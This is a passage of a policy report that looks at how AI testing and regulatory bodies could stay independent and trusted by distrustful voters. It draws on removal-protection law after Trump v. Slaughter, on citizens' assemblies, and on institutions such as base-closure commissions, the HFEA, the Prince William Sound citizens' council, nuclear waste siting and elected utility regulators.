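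This is a claim about input legitimacy, and many voters with populist attitudes would find it reasonable. But a presidential election is a very blunt way to control an agency. Someone who voted for Trump because of immigration was not expressing an opinion about competition law or AI testing. The three dissenting justices objected on other grounds, including that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice.

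On the same day, the Court let Cook keep her job at the Federal Reserve. It upheld the Fed governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling may not protect Cook permanently. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it as a narrow decision that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case. An AI commission could hardly use the Fed's exception, because the Court traces that tradition to the First and Second Banks of the United States, the first of which opened in 1791.

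The president could therefore almost certainly dismiss members of a new AI commission at will if it had the power to block a model or fine a developer. Congress could still make the commission harder to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate approval of members, or requiring a quorum or a supermajority for any decision. If the commission includes members of both parties, a supermajority requirement would give the minority a veto.

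These rules can stop a president from using the commission, but they can't make it act. A president who dislikes it can dismiss enough members to leave it unable to decide anything. If Congress requires developers to get approval before they release a powerful model, this holds up every release, and the companies will press the president to fill the seats. If Congress lets developers release a model unless the commission objects, they can release any model they like.

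Congress could instead set up a body that only tests AI systems and reports on them. The Court accepts that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. One example is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress and whose head the president cannot dismiss. A testing institute on this model could be independent of the White House, but it could not force a developer to hand over a model. Under *Slaughter*, Americans may have to choose between an independent AI body and one with power over developers, although the Court has not fully defined executive power and later cases could change its limits.

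Losing legal protection may harm public trust less than it harms independence. Of the six agencies compared here, only the Federal Reserve has such protection, and it is much less popular than the Weather Service, which, like the AI testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department. Formal independence doesn't seem to convince many people. KFF found that 40 per cent of adults had at least some confidence that the CDC could act without interference from outside interests, and 36 per cent said the same of the FDA and the EPA.

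People distinguish between an agency's scientists and the political appointees who run it. In February 2026, Annenberg found that 67 per cent had confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies and 43 per cent in the agencies' leaders, according to *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* in Becker's Hospital Review. That September, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Trust in government is sinking* that record shares of Americans called most civil servants competent (65 per cent) and committed to helping people like them (61 per cent), even as trust in government fell. People can therefore distrust "the government" and still trust the people who do its technical work.

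In *Slaughter*, the Court left it unclear how far Congress can protect such staff from dismissal. It did not question Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, so a law could require an AI agency to publish its testers' findings, with their reasons, before its leaders decide what to do. A president could still replace the leaders, but voters could see whether the leaders had overruled the testers.

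## Studies of citizens' assemblies and panels

Voters who distrust both AI testers and the politicians in charge of them might still listen to other voters. This is the idea behind a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. An assembly on AI could advise on which dangers the testers should look for and how much risk is acceptable, which are not purely technical questions. It could not replace the testers, because its members couldn't examine a model.

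### How an assembly works

A government or parliament usually chooses the question a citizens' assembly considers. Organisers then invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and most don't reply. For Climate Assembly UK, which House of Commons committees commissioned in 2019, organisers wrote to 30,000 households. About 1,700 people volunteered and just over 100 took part.

Volunteers tend to be more educated and more interested in politics than other people. Organisers therefore hold a second lottery among the volunteers, using quotas to match the final group to the population by age, sex, education and region. The British organisers also set a quota for concern about climate change so that environmentalists would not be overrepresented. An assembly on AI would need similar quotas for party support and trust in experts, since a group that matched the census could still include hardly anyone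 who distrusts scientists.

Small groups can also be unrepresentative by chance. If the public is evenly divided on a question, a random group of 100 will usually include between 40 and 60 supporters, but a group of 24 could easily have as few as seven or as many as 17.

Members meet over several days or weekends. They question experts, and often campaigners from each side, then talk in small groups with trained facilitators, who try to stop confident speakers from dominating. Finally they vote on recommendations. A parliament or the whole electorate nearly always makes the final decision, and *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites survey evidence that most citizens want this. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from the non-profit DemocracyNext, treats the period after the assembly as a separate stage, because somebody then has to act on the results.

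### Ireland's vote on abortion

Ireland has used assemblies for unusually divisive questions. From 1983, its constitution gave a fetus the same right to life as its mother, which made abortion illegal in nearly all cases. Many politicians were reluctant to address the subject. In 2016, parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by the judge Mary Laffoy, and abortion was its first topic.

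Over five weekends, members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides. In April 2017, 87 per cent of those voting opposed keeping the constitutional ban unchanged, and 64 per cent wanted to allow abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. Many politicians had expected more cautious recommendations. A parliamentary committee studied the report and recommended allowing abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks. The government called a referendum on lifting the ban and published an outline of the law it would pass if voters agreed. On 25 May 2018, 66 per cent of voters supported the change, and parliament passed the law that December.

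The assembly probably did not create this majority, since polls had already shown that most people wanted to loosen the ban. It had a clearer effect on politicians, who learned that a cross-section of the public would go further than they had thought safe. It is hard to say how much the assembly helped the losing third of voters accept the result, because they had also voted on the question themselves. Germann and colleagues cite a survey in which about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly and about half could identify basic features such as random selection, so many people voted without knowing much about it.

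Later Irish assemblies have had less success. In March 2024, about 68 per cent of voters rejected a constitutional amendment on the family, and 74 per cent rejected one on care. Both amendments had grown out of an assembly on gender equality. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so the defeat can't be read only as a rejection of the assembly's work. Still, a proposal that starts with randomly chosen citizens can lose badly in a referendum.

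### Oregon's one-page statements

Oregon uses a small panel to inform a scheduled public vote. Citizens there can put proposed laws on the ballot, and voters often know little about them beyond the advertising. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, around two dozen randomly selected voters spend several days questioning the two campaigns and independent experts. They then write a one-page statement of their main findings and the best arguments on each side, which the state prints in the official pamphlet it sends to voters.

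One of the first panels considered Measure 73, which set long minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and repeat drunk drivers. The panel opposed it by 21 votes to 3, partly because its broad wording might have caught teenagers who sent each other sexual pictures. The political scientist John Gastil and his colleagues tested the panel's written statement in an online experiment, and people who read it were much less likely to support the measure than people who did not. The measure still passed with 57 per cent of the vote, apparently because many voters never read the statement.

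In a later study, Gastil and Kristinn Már found that such statements by citizens' panels improved readers' knowledge even when the facts were awkward for their own party. This is encouraging for AI, where a panel could question testers about a safety report and write a page explaining what it means. But Oregon's voters receive the statement when they are deciding how to vote. There are no referendums on releasing AI models, so a page about a safety test would have to compete with other news for attention.

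### What distrustful citizens think of assemblies

In March 2020, the political scientist Jean-Benoit Pilet and his co-authors asked people in 15 Western European countries whether randomly selected citizens should make decisions instead of politicians. This proposal is much more radical than an ordinary assembly, which only advises. The average answer was about 4.3 on a scale from 0 (very bad idea) to 10 (very good idea). Eighteen per cent of people chose 0 and 6 per cent chose 10.

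People's opinions of political elites made the biggest difference to their support. Pilet and his co-authors measured these opinions with two statements from research on populism, including one that a few big interests run the government for their own benefit. With other characteristics held constant, support was 2.7 points higher among people with the worst opinion of elites than among those with the best. Support was also higher among people with less education and those who found politics too complicated. People in countries that had held many assemblies were no more supportive than people elsewhere.

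In *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?*, Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022) surveyed 2,039 Germans about assemblies. Respondents watched a short video and read arguments for and against various designs. They then compared imaginary assemblies in a conjoint experiment and rated each from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.25. Populist citizens gave higher ratings (4.38) than other people (4.12), but people dissatisfied with democracy gave slightly lower ratings (4.16) than satisfied people (4.36).

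The German and 15-country results are more consistent than they first seem. In both, people who were merely unhappy with how democracy works were no more supportive of assemblies than others, while people hostile to elites were more supportive. Among Germans, hostility to elites was associated with only a quarter of a point more support, which gives little reason to expect much enthusiasm from populist voters.

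Most Germans preferred an advisory assembly, started by the government, in which politicians sat alongside citizens. They also wanted a large group and a clear majority behind its recommendations. Populist and other disaffected citizens objected less to binding decisions and to assemblies without politicians, but they were mostly indifferent to these features. Populists also disliked online meetings, which is a problem for AI panels because several of the largest have met online.

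Germans were less willing to give an assembly a question about cryptocurrency, which is technical and of little interest to most people, than one about cutting emissions, which is technical but well known. Jobs or children's use of chatbots would probably suit an assembly better than the details of a hacking test.

### Whether losers accept the decision

Germann and colleagues came closest to measuring perceived legitimacy, because they told every respondent that the final decision had gone against their own preference. They first asked 1,309 Irish adults about a plan to pay every adult €200 a week in place of most other welfare benefits. Each respondent then read that either parliament or a referendum had made the final decision. In a third of cases, there was no citizens' assembly. In another third, an assembly had recommended what the respondent wanted, but the final decision went against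 its advice. In the rest, the assembly had opposed what the respondent wanted, and the final decision followed its advice.

Respondents rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision, both from 0 to 10. The table shows the average change in each rating.

| | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly took part and the decision followed its advice | +0.96 | +0.58 |
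| An assembly took part and the decision went against its advice | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| A referendum decided instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

A citizens' assembly made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision they disliked, but only if the decision followed its advice. A referendum had about twice the effect. When parliament or voters overruled the assembly, acceptance was about the same as without an assembly.

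An assembly's involvement affected ratings only among people who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or less out of 10. This is the best evidence that assemblies can help with distrustful voters, though the samples for these comparisons are smaller. The finding also concerns distrust of politicians, and someone who distrusts scientists may react differently to an assembly that has spent three weekends listening to scientists.

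The main result has another possible explanation. The decision went against every respondent, so the assembly had always disagreed with them when its advice was followed and agreed with them when it was not. Respondents may have found the decision easier to accept because ordinary citizens had studied the question and reached the opposite view, rather than because politicians had respected the assembly. Respondents did not change their minds about the payments more often in one version than in another, so the assembly did not simply persuade them. Under either explanation, a government that wants an assembly to help with an unpopular decision has to hold it before deciding and then follow its advice.

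Support for assemblies depends partly on agreeing with the outcome. Pilet and his co-authors told half of their respondents what share of their compatriots agreed with them about immigration, social benefits and European integration. People who learned they were in the majority became more favourable to an assembly on the subject, presumably because they expected to win. Goldberg and Bächtiger found that Germans were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to choose an assembly that had recommended what they wanted, and disaffected citizens cared about this as much as anyone else. But in the Irish experiment, people with little trust in politicians accepted a defeat more readily after an assembly had sided against them.

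### Who comes, who sets the agenda and who listens

The people who most like citizens' assemblies are among the least likely to attend one. Pilet and his co-authors point out that supporters tend to have less education and less political confidence, while participants usually have more of both. Many supporters apparently want people like them to take part but would rather not go themselves. Organisers can pay members, cover childcare and set quotas for distrustful people, but those who agree to spend four weekends with government officials may not resemble those who threw the invitation away.

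In early 2018, the Irish assembly discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random. The seven had joined after the votes on abortion, so they did not affect the results. A similar mistake could discredit an assembly on AI, where opponents already suspect a small network of friends and donors.

Critics also object that organisers can steer an assembly by choosing the question and the experts. Members who know little about a subject depend heavily on what they hear in the first few days. Organisers usually respond by asking people with opposing views to approve the briefing material and speakers. This works reasonably well for abortion, where the two sides are easy to identify. AI has more sides, including researchers who fear human extinction, researchers who find that fear absurd, and people mainly concerned about jobs or electricity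 bills. An assembly that heard only from testing organisations and AI companies would probably not convince voters who see both as part of the same elite.

France's climate convention is the best-known case of a government being accused of ignoring a citizens' assembly's results. President Macron set it up after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over fuel taxes. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 citizens worked out how to cut emissions fairly. Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. According to figures that Germann and colleagues cite, the government rejected 53 per cent of the recommendations and watered down or otherwise changed another 37 per cent. In early 2021, members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

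In the government's defence, nobody had elected the 150 citizens, and parliament would not be doing its job if it had to pass whatever they wrote. Some of the changed proposals also became law in a weaker form. But Macron could have kept his word while rejecting many proposals if he had promised only to answer each one with reasons, instead of promising to apply no filter.

The Irish experiment suggests that overruling an assembly once does little harm to the public's view of a decision. Germann and colleagues warn that nobody has tested what happens when governments overrule assemblies repeatedly. A parallel Belgian experiment by Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere found that rejecting both of two recommendations reduced legitimacy more than rejecting only one.

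### Panels on AI

Governments, universities and companies have all held public panels on AI. One reason is that, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, polls can give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals. So far, few of the panels have clearly affected a decision.

Taiwan is the strongest candidate for an exception. In March 2024, its digital ministry worked with Stanford University on an online deliberation about AI and false information, while scammers were using faked videos of celebrities in advertisements. According to a speech on SayIt, an archive of Taiwanese public meetings, more than 450 people took part in groups of ten facilitated by software, and 120 of them were practitioners rather than ordinary citizens. Participants favoured making online platforms verify who was behind an advertisement. That July, parliament passed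 an anti-fraud law with a similar requirement. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, credits the deliberation with shaping the law. But Tang helped to organise it, and a government facing a wave of scams might have acted anyway.

Belgium convened 60 randomly selected citizens in early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, to discuss Europe's future with AI. By then negotiators had agreed on the text of the EU's AI Act, so the panel came too late to influence the most important decision.

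In late 2024, an Irish patients' organisation held a 24-person jury on AI in health care. The jury wanted strong legislation and regulation (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). A parliamentary committee has since asked twice for a full citizens' assembly on AI. The first request was one of 85 recommendations in an interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). The second came in June 2026, when the committee's vice-chair said every sector of the economy would change (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

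University panels are independent, but no government has to answer them. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss assembly of 40 people who met in November 2025 and made 20 proposals. In spring 2026, the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 stakeholders, rather than a random sample, for a day. The resulting report, summarised in the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, recommended a proper citizens' assembly.

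The American panel most closely tied to an actual law was a Deliberative Poll that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025. In a Deliberative Poll, a sample of the public answers the same questions before and after discussing them. A control group answers without any discussion, so researchers can tell whether opinions changed because of the discussion or because of events in the news. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part. They discussed Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care, and considered what companies that build or use such systems should be responsible for.

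Colorado then rewrote the law before it took effect. The law firm Davis Polk describes the replacement as a narrower framework focused on transparency and disclosure. It came from a working group that included the president of the state's Chamber of Commerce, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The group met in private and backed its proposal unanimously. Voters who suspect that insiders write the rules would find more support for that in this process than in anything the 52 Coloradans did.

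Companies could act on a panel's advice much faster than a legislature could, but they choose the panel's questions. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks. They were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask about users' cultural norms instead of guessing.

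Executives from Cohere and Meta praised the forum, but Stanford's announcement mentions no product that a company changed because of it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the subject as product and policy decisions. The forum is useful market research, and outside academics and civil society groups checked the briefing material for balance. But a discussion of how agents should behave gives participants little chance to say that a company should not release them.

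In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later made at least one small change to the principles it used for its Claude models, adding one about respecting disability rights. Participants voted online without meeting, so the exercise was more like a petition than an assembly.

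Evidence on how deliberation affects Republicans and Democrats comes mainly from subjects other than AI. In a 2019 Deliberative Poll, the share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. In a later poll on reforming American democracy, 81 per cent of Republicans and 65 per cent of Democrats began dissatisfied with how democracy was working. Dissatisfaction fell after they discussed reforms together, as Stanford CDDRL reported in *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*. If people can move this far on immigration, they can probably move on AI, where the parties are closer together. But only a few hundred people take part, and everyone else keeps hearing from politicians.

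*Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI and finds that groups tended to shift towards the positions that members had spoken up for. The link was stronger when speakers gave good reasons, but new arguments had no such advantage over familiar ones.

The most ambitious proposal is for a global assembly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a smaller, certain meal of hare. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. Similarly, companies and countries might all prefer a shared slowdown and still race because they don't trust each other to keep to it.

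Landemore and Tang conclude that the competitors in the AI race need a way to check on each other and a witness they all believe. They argue that evaluators who are brought in by AI companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. A global assembly independent of companies and governments could be a more credible witness. Its members would still have to rely on technical experts to tell them whether a company was keeping its promises, so the problem of whom to believe would remain. It would also be hard to persuade American voters to support such an assembly, especially Republicans, most of whom want the United States to regulate AI independently. If seats were allocated by population, Americans would hold about 4% of them.

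## Institutions that share expert power with politicians, lay members or affected communities

Most citizens' assemblies give advice and then disband. Some older institutions give non-experts a firmer share of power, such as a vote on the experts' proposals, seats on the board, money to hire their own experts, or a veto. Five of these arrangements have lasted long enough to judge. Researchers do not seem to have surveyed populist or low-trust citizens about any of them, and polls comparing different parties' supporters are also missing. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the other three signs that an institution has kept its legitimacy: compliance with unwelcome decisions, survival when governments change, and no serious attempts to abolish it.

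### Military bases and the all-or-nothing vote

Closing an unneeded military base saves the whole country money but eliminates jobs in one district, so members of Congress defend their own bases and help colleagues defend theirs. In *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*, Tilghman (2025) traces the deadlock over closures to a 1977 law that required long assessments before any large closure and let opponents challenge them in court. In *The Limits of Delegation*, an article for the Cato Institute, the political scientist Kenneth Mayer describes a dairy farm that the Naval Academy opened in 1911 after a typhoid outbreak. The navy tried to close it in 1965, but Congress made closing it illegal for more than 30 years.

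Politicians also distrusted the Pentagon's experts. In 1990, Democrats complained that 98 per cent of the job losses on the defence secretary's list of proposed base closures were in their districts.

From 1988, Congress let temporary independent commissions choose which military bases to close. The Pentagon proposed a list, government auditors checked its data, and the commission held public hearings and could add or remove bases. The president then had to accept the final list or send it back. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days. Neither the president nor Congress could remove individual bases. Rejecting the list was also difficult because the president, who had just approved it, could veto the rejection.

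The five rounds, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, closed or shrank 424 bases or parts of bases, and Congress never rejected a list. According to Mayer, attempts to reject one in the first four rounds usually failed by at least seven to one. Members could still show voters that they had fought a list, and a congressman from San Antonio admitted that his speech against the 1995 list was probably a "primal scream".

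That list included two air force depots, in Texas and California, with about 23,000 civilian jobs between them. Both states mattered to President Clinton's re-election. He accepted the list but arranged for private contractors to take over the work on the same sites, which would have saved most of the jobs. Congress was furious and refused requests for new rounds of closures in 1997, 1998 and 1999, also because the easiest closures were over and the budget was moving into surplus.

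Congress relented and allowed a round in 2005, but it damaged the process in a different way. The round's one-off costs rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, and the commission itself called the Pentagon's forecast of savings "vastly overestimated". The Pentagon asked for another round in six consecutive budgets, for 2013 to 2018. Congress refused every time, and it has often banned spending even on planning one. In 2018 it let governors volunteer bases in their own states for closure. No governor had done so by April 2019, but only eight months had passed and the Pentagon had said it did not intend to use the power.

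Compliance with the commissions was very high, and presidents of both parties used them, but Congress let the law expire and has refused to renew it for two decades. The record also shows acceptance by politicians, who had agreed beforehand that some bases had to close. The end of the Cold War and large budget deficits made that agreement much easier. Mayer points out that Congress never gave similar power to commissions on Medicare or other benefits, where people disagreed about the aim as well as the details.

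A package vote could suit a list of dangerous AI capabilities. Experts would propose which abilities require testing and special precautions, and elected politicians would accept or reject the whole list, so a company could not lobby to remove the one item that affected it. The arrangement would probably also survive *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president would make the decision. But Congress has not agreed that AI companies must give anything up. An AI list could also be out of date before the vote, since a base closure commission typically deliberated for four months after years of Pentagon analysis. Much of the evidence would be secret, whereas the base commissions gained trust by holding public hearings. If a president accepted the list and then arranged an exemption for a favoured company, Congress might never agree to another list.

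### A lay majority at the fertility regulator

In 1978, a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Scientists could now keep human embryos in a laboratory, and many people thought scientists should not be free to decide what to do with them. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a licensing authority in 1984. The following year, a bill to ban embryo research won its first big vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, but it ran out of time to become law.

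Parliament eventually allowed research on embryos up to 14 days old, under licence from a new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires that doctors, people who work with embryos and people who fund such research make up at least a third but fewer than half of the ordinary members. None of them can be chair or deputy chair. According to the *Member of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority information pack for applicants*, no one who counts as a professional, such as a clinic director, can hold a lay post.

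Lay members, however, are not necessarily ordinary people. The health secretary appoints every HFEA member. Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA appoints new members* names two people who took lay seats, a former BBC correspondent and a journalist who also organised for a patients' charity. Both may have been excellent choices, but a voter who distrusts the media and the government could see them as part of the same elite as the doctors.

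The HFEA has made decisions that people had strong reasons to resent. In 2002 it refused to let Michelle and Jayson Whitaker choose an embryo whose tissue would match their seriously ill son's. They went to a clinic in Chicago, and the HFEA relaxed its rule two years later. It took more care over mitochondrial donation, which uses part of another woman's egg to prevent an inherited disease. The HFEA ran a public consultation in 2012, the Commons voted in favour by 382 to 128 in 2015, and a clinic in Newcastle got its licence in 2017. Opponents lost after a long public argument and a vote by MPs they could remove from office.

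The HFEA was not good at inspection, even with a lay majority. In 2007 it admitted that it had unlawfully obtained warrants to search a well-known doctor's clinics. A few years later, an audit found that nearly half of licensed clinics had missing or faulty forms about who was a child's legal parent, and some couples had to go to court to become the legal parents of children they were already raising.

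Governments have twice made serious plans to abolish the HFEA. Labour wanted to merge it with another regulator but gave up in 2007 after a parliamentary committee objected. In 2010 the Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition put it on a list of public bodies to abolish, but dropped the plan in 2013 after most people who answered a consultation opposed it. The HFEA has survived several changes of government. Clinics' compliance is harder to interpret, because treating patients without a licence is a crime.

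Some of this success comes from British politics. The main parties usually let MPs vote by conscience on questions about embryos, so supporting the regulator has never been a test of party loyalty. The same board in the United States would have had to work amid the fight over abortion. Parliament also made the most divisive decisions itself, including the 14-day limit, and left the HFEA to apply them.

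An AI institute could easily copy the membership rule. People who had worked for AI companies, testing groups or their donors could hold fewer than half the seats and could not be chair, which would answer some of the complaints about a small network of friends. But lay members would need security clearance to see classified results and would depend on the staff to explain them. Parliament would also have trouble finding an equivalent of the 14-day limit, which anyone can understand and a clinic can check by counting days. If ministers made the appointments, they would probably choose few lay members who distrust experts unless the law reserved places for people from outside the usual professions.

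### Oil money for a citizens' council

On 23 March 1989, Riki Ott, from the Alaskan fishing town of Cordova, told a meeting in Valdez that an oil spill was bound to happen eventually. Hartwell recounts in *Petroleum News* that the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef a few hours later. It spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. Until then, the oil industry had rejected any oversight by local citizens. Congress later identified complacency among companies and government regulators as a root cause.

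Cordova fishermen began talks that summer with Alyeska, the company that runs the oil terminal and the trans-Alaska pipeline. The talks led to the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC). Alyeska guaranteed the council annual funding, access to company facilities and independence in a contract that PWSRCAC's *History of the Council* dates to February 1990. Congress required such a council by law six months later. The contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline, according to PWSRCAC's *About the Council*.

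The council started with $2 million a year and renegotiates the amount with Alyeska every three years. Local governments, fishing businesses and other affected groups choose the board, which hires its own scientists and engineers. The council says Alyeska has essentially no control over its activities as long as they stay within the contract. It can review spill plans and advise on permits and tanker operations, but it can't order anyone to do anything. PolicyRisk's *Terminal and tanker oversight and monitoring* reports that federal law also bars the council from suing, except to enforce contracts.

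The council had some influence almost at once. Alyeska revised its spill plan in December 1989, and the council's members told Alaskan legislators that the revisions included their comments. A 1999 article by the political scientist George Busenberg compared two later disputes. In one, about toxic vapours from tankers during loading, Alyeska and the council each paid for studies, and their experts contradicted one another. In the other, about tugs to escort the tankers, the council, the industry and the regulators jointly supervised one research team. They accepted its findings, and the industry brought in a more powerful tug.

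Giving a community its own experts can therefore produce a stalemate in which each side believes the scientists it pays. Agreeing on the researchers in advance seems to work better. The council also needed its own experts to take part in the joint study as an equal, so the money was useful in both disputes.

Although Alyeska funds the council, the council published a report in 2023 that questioned whether the company was maintaining the terminal safely. The council has survived for more than 36 years under presidents of both parties, with no obvious serious attempt to abolish it, but this is weak evidence because the council can only advise. No one can say how much credit it deserves for the absence of another such spill, since tankers now have double hulls and escorts.

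The council also started with unusual advantages. Everyone in the region had seen the oil, and the council's members wanted safer shipping rather than an end to the oil trade on which Alaska depends. Ginsburg, Sterling and Gotteherer, who worked for the council, called it "a national experiment". In 1994 the marine scientist Rick Steiner proposed a national network of similar councils, but the only other one is still the council for Cook Inlet, Alaska, set up under the same 1990 law.

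For AI, the most useful part is combining compulsory funding with permanent access. Anthropic can end METR's access, and some evaluators depend on donations from AI companies' staff. A law could instead make the largest developers fund an outside council and set a minimum budget, so that the council could displease them without losing the money to pay its staff. The law could also guarantee the council access to each company for as long as it sells advanced models.

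Choosing the members would be the hard part. The towns and trades that depended on Prince William Sound were fairly easy to identify, but AI affects nearly everyone. Congress could give seats to organisations of nurses, teachers, programmers and parents, but every group it left out would have a reason to call the council unrepresentative. AI companies would also object to sharing details of their models with a group that might include their critics. METR's experience suggests that they would want the right to redact the council's reports.

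### Nuclear waste, with and without local consent

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for over 100,000 years. Most experts favour burying it deep underground, which means asking one place to take a risk on behalf of a whole country. The United States began with a fairly even-handed plan. A 1982 law required the Department of Energy to compare several sites and look for one repository in the west and another in the east. The department suspended the eastern search in 1986. The next year Congress passed what Nevadans called the "Screw Nevada" bill, which ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations and little influence in Washington.

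The law gave Nevada's governor a veto, but a simple majority in both houses of Congress could override it. Governor Kenny Guinn used it in 2002, and Congress overrode him within three months. Nevada then fought the project in court and through Harry Reid, a Nevadan who became Senate majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion. In his first term, President Trump asked Congress for money to revive the project, didn't get it, and then said he would respect Nevada's wishes. The United States still has no permanent repository for this waste.

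Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, also began by imposing its choices on communities. The places it picked for test drilling in the 1980s met with protests, including one in which residents kept watch over a mountain for 20 years. In 1992 SKB wrote to every Swedish municipality to ask for volunteers. Two in the north, Storuman and Malå, allowed early studies and then voted against going further, and SKB left both. It later concentrated on places that already had nuclear plants, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar.

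Swedish law let Östhammar refuse the repository, although the government could overrule a refusal in exceptional circumstances. The municipality also got money from a national waste fund to hire advisers and inform residents. SKB and the plants' owners promised to invest up to 2 billion kronor in the two finalists, with three-quarters going to the one not chosen, which made the payment look less like a bribe. Östhammar's council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7 in 2020, and the national government approved it in 2022, although a court had raised doubts about whether the copper containers would corrode. Finland gives host municipalities an absolute veto. Eurajoki, which also had a nuclear plant, voted to accept a repository in 2000 and now has one.

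The Nordic process does well on compliance, particularly because SKB accepted two refusals, and it survived several changes of government. Yucca Mountain fails on both counts, because Nevada never accepted the decision and a new president abandoned the project.

But Swedes and Finns trust their institutions much more than Americans do, and both successful municipalities already had nuclear plants nearby that provided jobs. Switzerland is also a high-trust country, yet voters in the canton of Nidwalden rejected plans for a repository in 1995 and 2002, and the Swiss parliament then abolished the cantonal veto. Communities may refuse consent even where trust is high, and governments may remove their veto when they dislike the result.

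The United States has also buried some nuclear waste. Carlsbad, New Mexico, lobbied to host a repository for waste from nuclear weapons, and the site opened in 1999. For years the federal government paid for an independent group to check the science on the state's behalf. The state still fought parts of the plan in court, but Carlsbad's experience suggests that local support and independent experts can help in a less trusting country. It is also a reason to doubt that American distrust alone explains the failure in Nevada.

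Local consent would be easiest to copy for AI data centres, because a data centre has neighbours who can vote on it. Developers could pay for the town's engineers and accept a refusal. Towns could also decide whether their schools or police use a particular AI system. Local consent would not work for the release of a model, which reaches every town at once. Even for nuclear waste, the community is hard to define. Officials in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, have supported the project against the wishes of their state. In Sweden, 30 years passed between SKB's letter and the government's approval, and no AI company will wait that long.

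### Utility regulators who face elections

Most American households can't choose their electricity company, so each state has a commission that controls what the companies charge. Like other expert regulation, the work involves a lot of accounting and engineering. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, but voters elect them in ten (Skibell, 2026, *How Georgia supercharged sleepy utility board elections*).

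The best-known argument for electing regulators comes from the economists Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*. Voters choose a governor on many issues at once, such as schools, taxes and crime. Few change their vote because of the governor's choice of utility commissioner, but electricity companies care about it a great deal, so the governor risks few votes by pleasing them. When voters choose the commissioner directly, electricity is the only issue in the race, and a candidate who favours consumers has an advantage. In an earlier version, Besley and Coate wrote that policy under appointed regulators reflects the preferences of "party elites and special interests", which is close to the populist view.

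They tested the theory on several decades of data from American states and found lower household electricity prices where voters elected the regulators. Other research is less consistent. Boyes and McDowell (1989), in *The selection of public utility commissioners*, noted that many earlier studies had found no difference. *Do elections prevent regulatory capture?* examined electricity and gas prices and found that elected commissioners' decisions favoured both households and industrial customers, which it treats as some evidence against capture. States rarely change how they choose commissioners, so researchers mostly have to compare different states, and those with elections may have had cheaper power for other reasons.

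Low prices can also have drawbacks. John Formby and colleagues found in 1995 that electricity companies in states with elected commissioners had worse bond ratings, which makes borrowing and building more expensive. A regulator seeking re-election may also put off repairs that would raise customers' bills now.

Elections let voters remove a captured regulator, but they also let companies legally help choose regulators through campaign donations. Floodlight's *Utility regulators take millions from industries they oversee. What could go wrong?* examined donations of $250 or more to 54 commissioners who won elections in nine states over ten years. More than a third of the money, over $13.5 million, came from fossil fuel and electricity interests. In Alabama their share was almost 55 per cent.

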